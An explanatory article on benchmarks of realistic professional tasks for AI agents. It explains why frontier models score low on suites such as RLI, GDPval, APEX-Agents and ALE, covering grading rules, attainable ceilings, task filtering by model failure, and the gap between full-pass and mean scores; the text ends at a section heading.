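# Why frontier AI models score low on new suites of realistic professional tasks, and how to read a low score

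## What are realistic professional task suites, and what do their scores report?

A realistic professional task suite is a benchmark that tests AI models on many separate pieces of work of the kind people do for pay, such as a price quote in a spreadsheet, a legal analysis, a floor plan, or a one-minute advertisement. Each piece gets its own grade, and the grades combine into one overall score. Several companies and research groups have built such suites since 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason, which is that models were approaching the maximum score on earlier exam-style benchmarks.

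Top scores differ widely between these suites. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them for the research institute Epoch AI. As of February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's suite of tasks from 44 occupations; 30% on APEX-Agents, a suite of banking, consulting and law tasks from the company Mercor; and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of freelance projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the RLI, and Brand and Burnham thought it might also beat the top GDPval score if OpenAI tested it.

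Newer models score higher, but gaps remain. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it reported 41.3% on RLI at the model's high-effort setting. A week earlier, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) had introduced a suite on which the best model scored 12%. By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on that suite (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for an employee, although two of the six top its index of general capabilities.

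This spread comes partly from what the models can do and partly from what each score counts. Following a single task from start to finish makes the effect of scoring easier to see.

### One project, from brief to grade

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI created RLI. Its 240 projects are mostly jobs that freelancers had already done. Each has a brief, input files and a human deliverable. A deliverable is the file or set of files that a task asks for, and the human deliverable is what the professional produced. The same professional supplied the brief and inputs, so at least one person has completed the job with that material. Ten projects are public, and *The RLI public set* keeps the brief and inputs in one folder and the professional's work in another.

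In one project, a client wants to change the centre stone of an engagement ring from an emerald cut (a rectangle with trimmed corners) to a marquise cut (an oval with pointed ends) and keep the rest of the ring the same. The only input is an image containing a reference photo and a table of specifications. The deliverables are an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and in yellow gold.

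The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, includes the project among its examples and gives results for three newer models working as agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. The harness (many papers call it a scaffold) is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Claude Fable 5 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as its harness, with an extra tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $150 per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first one revised it. This kind of effort to get a model's best performance through its harness, instructions, time and budget is called elicitation.

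Then people graded the result. Under the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues describe, an evaluator reads the brief, opens the input files and compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's, taking at most 20 minutes (the average at launch was 11.4). The evaluator chooses one of three grades:

1. The AI's work falls short of the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
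2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is also better overall.

Three evaluators grade independently, and the majority decides. Brand and Burnham note that the number of judges in later rounds of RLI testing is not stated. The evaluators do not use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for grading a deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but often found them insufficient, particularly in design, where work could meet the listed criteria and still look amateurish.

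Fable 5's ring was much better than the rings from earlier models, but it still failed. On closer inspection, the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were rounded in a way that the Center for AI Safety called low-effort, and the ring would not have passed as finished work. A model's automation rate is the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. It gives no partial credit, so the ring added no more to Fable 5's rate than an empty file would have.

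Fable 5's automation rate in that round was 15.8%, meaning that it produced an acceptable substitute for a professional's work on about 38 of 240 projects. The other 202 or so include near misses like the ring as well as hopeless attempts, all of which count equally as failures.

### Five suites and how they differ

RLI is unusual in using old commissions almost unchanged. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own past work. Other experts in the same occupation then rank unlabelled deliverables, some made by people and some by models. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

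*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on simulated client engagements. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner or analyst and worked on an invented project for five to ten days, producing realistic emails, spreadsheets and slides. Each of these "worlds" contains 166 files on average. The experts then wrote tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files, most of which are irrelevant to any given task.

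Agents' Last Exam (ALE; Sun, Han et al., 2026), a project led by the University of California, Berkeley, has the broadest coverage, with 55 fields of digital work. Experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The designers wanted results that a computer could check, so they rejected any task that could be graded only by asking a model whether the output looked right. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, still need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

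*Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the suite with the most material. Its four simulated projects each run for several weeks and together contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

| Suite | Tasks | Source of tasks | Human time per task | Grader | Headline measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
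| GDPval | 1,320 (220 public) | Experts, from their own past work | 7 hours on average | Experts, comparing unlabelled deliverables | Share of comparisons the AI wins or ties |
| RLI | 240 (10 public) | Mostly completed freelance jobs | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 | Human evaluators, majority of three | Automation rate |
| APEX-Agents | 480 (all public) | Experts, within 33 simulated projects | 1.82 hours on average (estimate) | AI judge with a rubric | Full-pass rate on a single run |
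| ALE | 1,490 (150 public) | Experts' completed projects | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts | Full-pass rate |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 (all private) | Experts, within four simulated projects | Not stated | AI judges, with rubrics and comparisons | Elo rating |

The human times in the table come from different kinds of evidence. Freelancers reported their own hours for RLI, whereas experts estimated the APEX-Agents figure. When other experts did 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. RLI's mean overstates the length of a typical project because a few jobs took 100 hours or more. Half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. ALE's task count includes 323 tasks that were still waiting for quality control when Sun and colleagues published.

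The headline measure of APEX-Agents and ALE is the full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement for full credit. They also report a mean score, the average when partial credit counts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash led APEX-Agents at launch with a full-pass rate of 24.0%, and its mean score on the same runs was 39.5%.

The table leaves out how each suite's developers chose which tasks to keep. Some used filtering by model failure, which means keeping a task because one or more models failed it. This lowers the launch score, the best result at first publication, before any model is scored on the finished suite.

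### Two meanings of "ceiling"

Writers on benchmarks use "ceiling" for both the best that models have done and the best that anyone could do. Vidgen and colleagues, who ran each agent eight times on every task, use it in the first sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 23.0% of single runs, but it succeeded at least once in eight runs on 40.0% of the tasks. They describe the share of tasks with at least one success as an indicative ceiling on what current agents can do. Brand and Burnham mean the best that anyone could do when they call the ceiling on GDPval's win rate unclear, because some of the human deliverables may be so good that they leave little room for improvement.

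A suite's attainable ceiling is the highest score a flawless worker could get. It depends on the test, not the models, and is below 100% if some tasks or graders are faulty. Headroom is the gap between this ceiling and the best score so far, which rises whenever someone releases a better model. Suppose a tenth of a suite's tasks are impossible because their input files are missing. The attainable ceiling is then 90%, so if the best model scores 81%, the headroom is nine points. A reader who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate nineteen. A suite reaches saturation when the top models score so close to the attainable ceiling that its scores no longer distinguish them.

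Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, since its designers can replace the human deliverables used for comparison with stronger ones, including ones produced by models. This would keep the suite useful for ranking but change what the score means, because winning half the comparisons against an experienced accountant is a different achievement from winning half against last year's best model.

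Scores also lose information when nearly all of them lie close to zero, which is called a floor effect. When RLI launched in October 2025, its six agents had automation rates between 0.8% and 2.5%, or between two and six projects out of 240. A single lucky project was worth 0.4 percentage points. To address this, Mazeika and colleagues added a second measure, the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Evaluators see deliverables from two agents and choose the one closer to acceptable. The ratings summarise many such choices, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated agent. The six agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509, and the order changed somewhat, with ChatGPT agent ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had completed more projects.

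### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

An Elo rating has no natural zero or maximum, so its meaning depends on the reference point the designers choose. On RLI, a rating of 1,000 represents the human professionals. On AA-Briefcase, it represents OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early December 2026, the leader in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* was Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort, with a rating of 1,811 in Artificial Analysis' own harness, Stirrup. That rating is far above GPT-5.5's, but it doesn't show how the model compares with people or what share of the tasks it completed. When AA-Briefcase launched in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met all the rubric's criteria on only 3% of the tasks.

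A rating is even easier to misread when it is converted into a number that looks like a percentage. To include AA-Briefcase in its overall index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,811 becomes 0.66, which doesn't mean the model did two thirds of the work.

Even true percentages are hard to compare across suites, because professional-level work does not score the same on each. On GDPval, two equally good professionals would each win or tie about half the comparisons between them, or somewhat more if ties were common, so a score around 50% already suggests parity. Patwardhan and colleagues interpret the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved in their first tests this way. On APEX-Agents, the experts' own reference answers pass every criterion, so competent work should score near 100%. An agent that scored 48% on both would be roughly a professional's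 equal on GDPval but would fail more than half the time on APEX-Agents.

A human baseline, meaning the score that qualified people get on the same tasks under the same grading, would help here. The professional's deliverable in RLI is the standard against which other work is judged, not a baseline in this sense, although Mazeika and colleagues call it a human baseline. A baseline would require several other jewellers to work from the same ring brief, and evaluators to decide how often their rings matched the original.

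Human working time is a poor common scale for comparing the suites, because longer tasks are not consistently harder for models. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three suites, yet in February its top score was much lower than that of GDPval, whose tasks are almost four times as long. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken a person and found that the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours went up. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

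The kind of work a suite contains seems to matter more. RLI leans towards video, 3D models and audio, partly because its evaluators must be able to judge the result in a web viewer. GDPval is mostly research and writing. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written reply, not a file. Scores can differ widely even between suites with similar formats. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 reaches 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks, and 23.3% on the part of ALE that agents can attempt without a graphical desktop. ALE's tasks are plainly harder for that agent, but the two figures can't be used to convert other agents' scores from one suite to the other, because another agent's score might fall by more or less.

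The safest comparison is between agents on the same version of one suite, with the same graders and equally good harnesses. Differences between harnesses are easy to overlook. In RLI's first round, GPT-5 scored 1.7% in a command-line harness and 0.8% in one that operated a desktop. With scores this low, that doubling reflects a difference of only two projects.

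## How is the difficulty of a new suite set before launch?

Developers largely settle how hard a suite will be when they choose its tasks. Some collect work that clients have already paid for, and some ask experts to write tasks. Others try draft tasks on current models and keep the ones that the models fail, or sort the finished tasks by how many agents can do them. The same launch score means something different in each case.

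### Collecting past work

RLI comes closest to a sample of real jobs. Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform, and dropped those that did not suit a standardised test. For example, they dropped local photography because it is physical, search-engine optimisation because its results take time to show, and back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer. They posted a job advert for each of the remaining 43 categories, recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 past projects, paying $41 on average. Over several rounds of review, they removed projects that were unsuitable, such as those that required human interaction or produced files that the viewer could not show. The final 240 projects include some that the team found online and used with their makers' permission. They fall into 23 of the 64 categories.

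These exclusions depend on whether a project can be tested, regardless of whether a model can do it. The launch score therefore estimates how often the best agent of October 2025 could have replaced the freelancer on projects of this kind, which was about one time in forty. This reading is supported by the fact that the projects took people about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs.

Keeping models out of the selection doesn't make the sample neutral, because the score still depends on which work is easy to collect and judge. Mazeika and colleagues say that models already do relatively well at software, research and writing, so leaving out back-end programming probably lowered the score, even though it was done for a practical reason. The freelancers also chose which old projects to sell, and those with large portfolios may have offered their more impressive pieces.

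### Asking experts to write tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues used economic statistics to choose the occupations for GDPval. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, looked for the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations and matched them to the US government's list of what people in that occupation do. Other experts rated the tasks for difficulty and for how well they represented the job. People reviewed each task five times on average, and models also screened it.

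Reviewers checked GDPval's tasks for quality and representativeness. Brand and Burnham mention a basic complexity filter, which was that a task should seem to need substantially more than five minutes. GDPval's launch score of 47.6% therefore measures performance on work that experienced people consider typical of their jobs. It doesn't estimate a share of the economy's work, because every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, however many people it employs.

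Experts who write tasks also decide how much help the brief gives. GDPval's prompts contain the full context, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues ran a version with less context, the models did worse. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. These choices probably make it easier than the jobs it draws on. RLI's lack of back-end programming probably has the opposite effect, making it harder than the freelance market.

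### Keeping the tasks that models fail

The clearest published example of filtering by model failure is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an academic exam of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised it and later organised RLI, which used a very different selection rule. For the exam, contributors first had to submit each question to several leading models, and a question went forward only if the models could not answer it. For multiple-choice questions, where a guess sometimes works, the models on average had to do worse than chance.

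Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions proved too hard for the models. After expert review, 2,500 made the final set. The organisers also encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding answer options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

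When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call such low scores "partially by design". Riemer and Peter (2026) write in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that "The low scores were the point." The launch score measures how models do on questions that similar models had just failed. If models always gave the same answer to the same question, the models used to filter the questions would score zero on the exact-match ones. Phan and colleagues attribute scores above zero to inconsistent answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

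APEX-Agents used a looser procedure. While writing a task, an expert could check the output of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and, in the words of Vidgen and colleagues, "adversarially iterate". This let the expert change a task until the model failed, instead of discarding tasks that the model passed. They don't describe a maximum pass rate for tasks. The best launch score, 24.0%, therefore comes from tasks that experts had the chance to make harder for agents of the same generation, and it doesn't estimate how much of a banker's or lawyer's work an agent could do.

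### How much filtering can lower a score

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose developers have a pool of 1,000 tasks. Model A passes 700 of them 90% of the time, 200 of them 50% of the time, and 100 of them 10% of the time. It should pass 630 + 100 + 10 = 740 tasks in the whole pool, a score of 74%. The developers run Model A, keep only the tasks it fails, and test it again on those.

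| Model A's chance of passing | Tasks in the pool | Expected to remain after one failure | Expected to remain after three failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 700 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 72.9 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 260 | 98.6 |
| Expected score on a fresh run | 74% | 47% | 21% |

Only the tasks have changed. Model A still scores 47% on the tasks it failed once because chance partly determines which tasks remain. Seventy of these 260 tasks are easy ones that it happened to fail, and it will pass most of them next time. Requiring three failures in a row removes nearly all of these easy tasks. The hardest group, which made up a tenth of the pool, then makes up almost three quarters of the suite.

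Filtering lowers a model's expected score only if the tasks differ in difficulty for that model. Let *m* be the model's average chance of passing a task and *V* the variance of that chance across the pool, which measures how much the difficulty differs. After one round of filtering, the expected score is *m* − *V* ÷ (1 − *m*). In the example, *V* is 0.070, so the drop is 0.070 ÷ 0.26, or 27 points. If Model A had the same 74% chance on every task, *V* would be zero. Its failures would be due to chance alone, so its expected score on the remaining tasks would still be 74%.

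### Why other models lose less

Suppose that Model B also scores 74% on the pool but was not used to filter it. Filtering lowers B's score only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both models, so the formula uses the covariance between their chances of passing instead of the variance. B drops to 47%, as A does, if its chances match A's on every task, and stays at 74% if they are unrelated to A's. If the chances are identical on a random half of the tasks and unrelated on the rest, B scores about 60% after one round of filtering. If the filter keeps only tasks that A fails three times in a row, B scores 47% and A scores 21%.

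Real models seem to struggle with many of the same tasks. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' responses with people's across published experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. But in some experiments, one model matched people well while the other was near chance. These are psychological experiments, not professional tasks, but they suggest that filtering tasks against one company's model will also lower another company's score, by a good part of the drop in the first model's score.

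Filtering also distorts rankings. A and B are equally good on the whole pool, but after one round of filtering B leads by 13 points. The APEX-Agents launch results fit this pattern. The three models that task writers could use all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers did not have, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. Flash is a lighter model than Gemini 3 Pro, so its higher score is odd. If the writers made tasks harder specifically for Pro, that would help to explain it.

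Vidgen and colleagues do not test this explanation, and there are others. GPT-5.2 is a later model than GPT-5. Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have worked longer on each task. Grok 4 was also unavailable to the writers, yet it scored only 15.2%. Comparing results on the tasks that writers had toughened against each model would be a better test. Until someone does that, a lead of five or six points over a model used in building the suite is weak evidence of a better agent.

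### Sorting tasks into tiers

ALE handles difficulty partly through its entry rules and partly through labels. At entry, a task must be a whole piece of work that would take an expert substantial time. Sun and colleagues reject "apply a color filter" in a video editor as too narrow, but they would accept moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. They then sort the public tasks into three tiers:

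- Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete.
- Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks and covers each of the suite's 55 fields at least once.
- Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks, on which most agents have a full-pass rate of 0%.

At launch in 2026, the Codex harness with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall full-pass rate, 24.0%. It scored 38.1% on Near-Term, 22.7% on Full-Spectrum and 0.0% on Last-Exam. The Claude Code harness with Claude Fable 5 scored 34.3%, 20.9% and 0.0% on the same tiers. A few configurations passed one of the 38 Last-Exam tasks (2.6%).

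The abstract of Sun and colleagues' paper cites an average full-pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier as a sign that it is far from saturated. This is true but nearly circular, because the tier is defined by current agents' failure. A score of zero on it shows that the designers found 38 tasks that agents could not do, but not how common such tasks are in anyone's job. Including these tasks also lowers Codex's overall score from a little over 30% to 24%.

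Full-Spectrum is more informative about breadth, since Sun and colleagues chose its tasks for coverage. It has only about one task per field, though, so it can show roughly how an agent does across many kinds of digital work but not in any one of them. Because the suite is split into tiers, readers can see how much of the failure comes from tasks selected for being hard, which a single score would hide. The labels will become outdated, because "Near-Term" describes what agents of mid-2026 could partly do, and a later model may pass tasks in all three tiers.

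### Two suites that stayed easy

Developers who try to make a suite hard don't always succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, and works only through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A script then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, all at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis' own browser harness, had mean scores of 98%.

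During development, Artificial Analysis reviewed several ways to make the tasks harder, including hardening a task until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts of tasks that had caused failures. None produced fair tasks that separated the top models on their use of the browser. Two tasks that ask the agent to follow a drawn line account for most of the points the leading models lose. On the other 50, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. Adding more line-following tasks would have lowered the scores, but the suite would then have tested eyesight rather than office work. The formula above suggests that filtering can do little when a model does nearly everything well, because there is hardly any difficulty to concentrate.

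Artificial Analysis published an article about its findings instead of launching the suite as a benchmark. If other developers also hold back suites that the top models have already mastered, the suites that do launch will understate what models can do. Developers would then be filtering whole suites by model failure, which could happen even if they all sampled tasks fairly. Nobody outside these companies knows how many suites they have shelved.

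In the other case, a benchmark used filtering and still came out easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wanted questions that people find simple and models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, tried each one four times on five models, and kept it if any model got it wrong at least once. For each question they kept, they also wrote close variants, which at least one of seven models had to get wrong at least once in four tries. The finished benchmark has 544 questions. On a single try without tools, the five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly.

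This filter was very weak. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error over 20 independent tries is 64%, so most such questions would survive. Under the stricter kind of rule used for Humanity's Last Exam, all five models would have to fail the question on one try each. If their errors were independent, about one such question in three million would survive. Real errors are not independent, but the difference between the two rules is still very large. A paper can Describe either rule as a requirement that models fail, whether it means at least one model or all of them.

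Kelly and colleagues also removed questions that people found hard. Four people tried each original question, and the team kept it only if at least three got it right. Sixteen of the 18 tested models also had the advantage of coming out after the team had finished collecting questions, so they were newer than the models whose errors were used to select the questions. However, the team did use outputs from the tested models to help audit the questions and choose which variants to drop. The weakest of the 18, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at high effort, scored 68.7%, so the benchmark does separate weaker models from strong ones.

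Builders can lower the top score without finding harder questions by making the scoring stricter. Kelly and colleagues did this to leave the leading models room to improve. They kept the questions but grouped each with three variants, and counted the group as passed only if a model answered all four correctly on each of four tries, 16 correct answers in all. The same five models then averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

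### Is deliberate difficulty a good idea?

The main argument for filtering is that an easy suite soon stops being useful. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older, widely used academic test, which left little room to measure improvement. In the example pool, even a perfect model could beat Model A by only 26 points. After three rounds of filtering, the same improvement would show as 79 points. Filtering seems to have kept Humanity's Last Exam useful for somewhat longer. Riemer and Peter report that in January 2026, a year after launch, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, while GPT-5 had 25.3%. The exam still separated the best models, and the top score left more than 60 points for improvement.

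Cost is another reason for developers to filter out easy tasks. Sun and colleagues report that one run of a frontier agent on one ALE task costs $3 to $10 on average. A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, costs money to run but doesn't help rank them. A developer who only wants to compare models should therefore prefer tasks of medium difficulty to the hardest available. Filtering out too many easier tasks produces a floor effect, in which most agents score near zero.

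Filtering may leave a suite that no longer represents the work. If the pool of 1,000 tasks was a fair sample of an analyst's job, a firm that wants to know how much of the job Model A can do needs the 74% figure. The 21% figure comes from a suite in which the hardest tenth of the job makes up nearly three quarters of the test. Filtering also concentrates faulty tasks, since a task that nobody can pass will get through any filter that selects for difficulty.

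Brand and Burnham say that rounds of refinement made the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and that it is unclear how far this made them unrepresentative of actual work. Kelly and colleagues say their own benchmark has the same limit, because it covers elementary tasks selected to expose blind spots rather than a uniform sample of what people ask models every day.

I think both sides are right about different uses of a score. Filtering suits a suite meant to rank models or find their weaknesses, but it spoils one meant to estimate what share of work models can do. A filtered suite misleads readers when its name or headline suggests that it estimates this share. Developers could repair much of the damage by publishing the models' scores on the tasks before filtering, or at least the share of tasks they rejected. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough version of this. Only about 19% of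 attempts produced a question that passed the filter. In the other 81%, the models did well enough for the question to be rejected, even though contributors were trying to stump them. o1's score of 8.0% on the finished exam gives a very different impression.

### The builders' interests

Some of the organisations behind these suites have a commercial interest in what the scores show. The data company Scale AI co-built both RLI and Humanity's Last Exam. Mercor built APEX-Agents and runs a marketplace for expert labour, which supplied the 256 experts who worked on the suite. In the APEX-Agents paper, Vidgen and colleagues write that the mean score can be more useful for training than the full-pass rate because it rewards partial progress. They also describe their testing software as a way to run agents in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where models learn by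 trial and error. ALE comes from a university-led project, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge financial and credit support from Snorkel AI, another data company, and from UniPat AI. Two members of the ALE team work at Snorkel AI.

A company that supplies expert-written data has a reason to prefer a low launch score, because it stands to gain when a suite shows that models lack skills such data might teach. A company that sells models has the opposite incentive, at least when its own model is being tested. OpenAI built GDPval and Google built Humanity's First Exam, and each tests its own models on its own benchmark. None of the papers shows that a commercial interest changed the difficulty of a suite, but these interests are a reason to look for a published selection rule and for results from testers with no stake in the score.

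Some results went against the builder's interest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led OpenAI's first GDPval results, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the results on Google's suite, even though a Google model did the grading.

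## How much of a low score comes from the rule for full credit?

An agent can do most of a task well and still score zero on it if the suite gives credit only for perfect work. When developers publish both a full-pass rate (*P*) and a mean score (*M*) for the same runs, a reader can calculate the agent's average score on the tasks it did not fully pass. Each full pass counts as a whole task in both figures, so *M* − *P* is the credit for flawed or unfinished work, and the average is (*M* − *P*) ÷ (1 − *P*). An average near 100% means that most failures were near misses, while one near zero means that the agent left most of the work undone and partial credit would barely have raised its score.

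Sun and colleagues report that Codex with GPT-5.5 had mean scores of 64.7%, 36.0% and 11.2% on ALE's three tiers, from easiest to hardest. Combined with its full-pass rates, these scores imply that the tasks it failed had an average score of 43% on the easiest tier and 11% on the hardest.

Legal work gives a very different result. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a test of 28 models on 120 private tasks from it. Claude Fable 5, which ranked first in July, met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 17 tasks (14.2%). Thirteen models fully passed none.

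| Suite and agent | Mean score | Full-pass rate | Difference in points | Average on tasks not fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE Near-Term (Codex, GPT-5.5) | 64.7% | 38.1% | 26.6 | 43% |
| ALE Full-Spectrum (Codex, GPT-5.5) | 36.0% | 22.7% | 13.3 | 17% |
| ALE Last-Exam (Codex, GPT-5.5) | 11.2% | 0.0% | 11.2 | 11% |
| APEX-Agents (Gemini 3 Flash) | 39.5% | 24.0% | 15.5 | 20% |
| Harvey LAB-AA, July 2026 (Claude Fable 5, Stirrup) | 93.6% | 14.2% | 79.4 | About 93% |

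The rule for full credit therefore accounts for nearly all of the shortfall on the legal suite and much less elsewhere. On ALE's hardest tier, for example, partial credit would have raised Codex's score from 0% to 11%.

AA-Briefcase falls in between. Fable 5's full-pass rate was 3% at the June 2026 launch. The stronger models, which Artificial Analysis defines as those that pass at least 30% of the rubric's checks, passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. A partial-credit score would therefore be far above 3% but would still show a lot of missing work. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

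The suite's headline rating gives credit for partial progress. Artificial Analysis converts each model's rubric results into simulated matches against other models, then combines these with judges' comparisons of the models' analysis and presentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard in early December, 15 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, with an error margin of about ten points on each rating. The ratings don't show how many tasks either model completed without a mistake.

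### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has 20 criteria and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 90% per criterion the chance is 12%, and at 98% it is 67%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Full pass with 5 criteria | With 20 criteria | With 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.2% |
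| 95% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 55% |

Harvey's tasks belong in the right-hand column. According to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB*, the first version of LAB had more than 75,000 criteria for more than 1,200 tasks, or about 60 per task. With that many criteria, an agent needs to meet each one almost 99% of the time to have an even chance of a full pass.

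A small difference between models in the share of criteria they meet can become a large difference in the share of tasks they pass. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a separate test on Harvey's private tasks. It met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and passed 16.3%. Vals AI runs Harvey's harness with some changes, so its scores are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

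Faults in the test compound across criteria in the same way. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an agent has met, a flawless worker would score 55% on tasks with 60 criteria (last row of the table). Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks before the current version. If each had been in a different task, they would have made 14% of the tasks impossible to pass but lowered the mean score by only about a quarter of a point.

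### What happens when errors are linked

Real errors are correlated. A wrong figure early in a spreadsheet can cause failures on every criterion that depends on it, and some tasks are harder than others across all their criteria. Both effects concentrate failures in fewer tasks, so more tasks have no failures than if errors were independent.

Suppose the agent that meets 95% of 20 criteria on average meets every criterion on half the tasks and, on the other half, has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. Its mean score is still 95%, but its full-pass rate rises from 36% to 56%. If it met either all 20 criteria or none on each task, its full-pass rate would be 95%, the highest possible with that mean. If it missed exactly one criterion on every task, the rate would be zero. A mean score therefore sets an upper limit on the full-pass rate but gives little indication of how far below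 that limit the rate will be.

In the published results, whether a model meets one criterion in a task is strongly linked to whether it meets the others. Fable 5 met 93.6% of criteria. If each task had 60 independent criteria, it would have fully passed about 2% of tasks, but it passed 14.2%. This comparison is rough because the number of criteria varies from task to task. Models also differ in how their errors are spread across tasks. On Vals AI's version, Meta's Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max (95.5% against 95.7%) but passed more tasks (25.0% against 21.3%).

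APEX-Agents averages only 4.06 criteria per task. If Gemini 3 Flash had met each criterion independently 39.5% of the time, it would have passed about 2% of the tasks. It actually passed 24.0%, because it tended to get a task either wholly right or mostly wrong.

A short rubric can still be strict. Vidgen and colleagues explain that many of their banking tasks ask for a single value, but to get it right an agent must update many intermediate values correctly. One such task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from one file and the earnings from another. An agent that finds the right price but the wrong earnings scores zero under both the mean score and the full-pass rule. A rubric with a criterion for each step would give the same answer partial credit.

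### Grading with a gate

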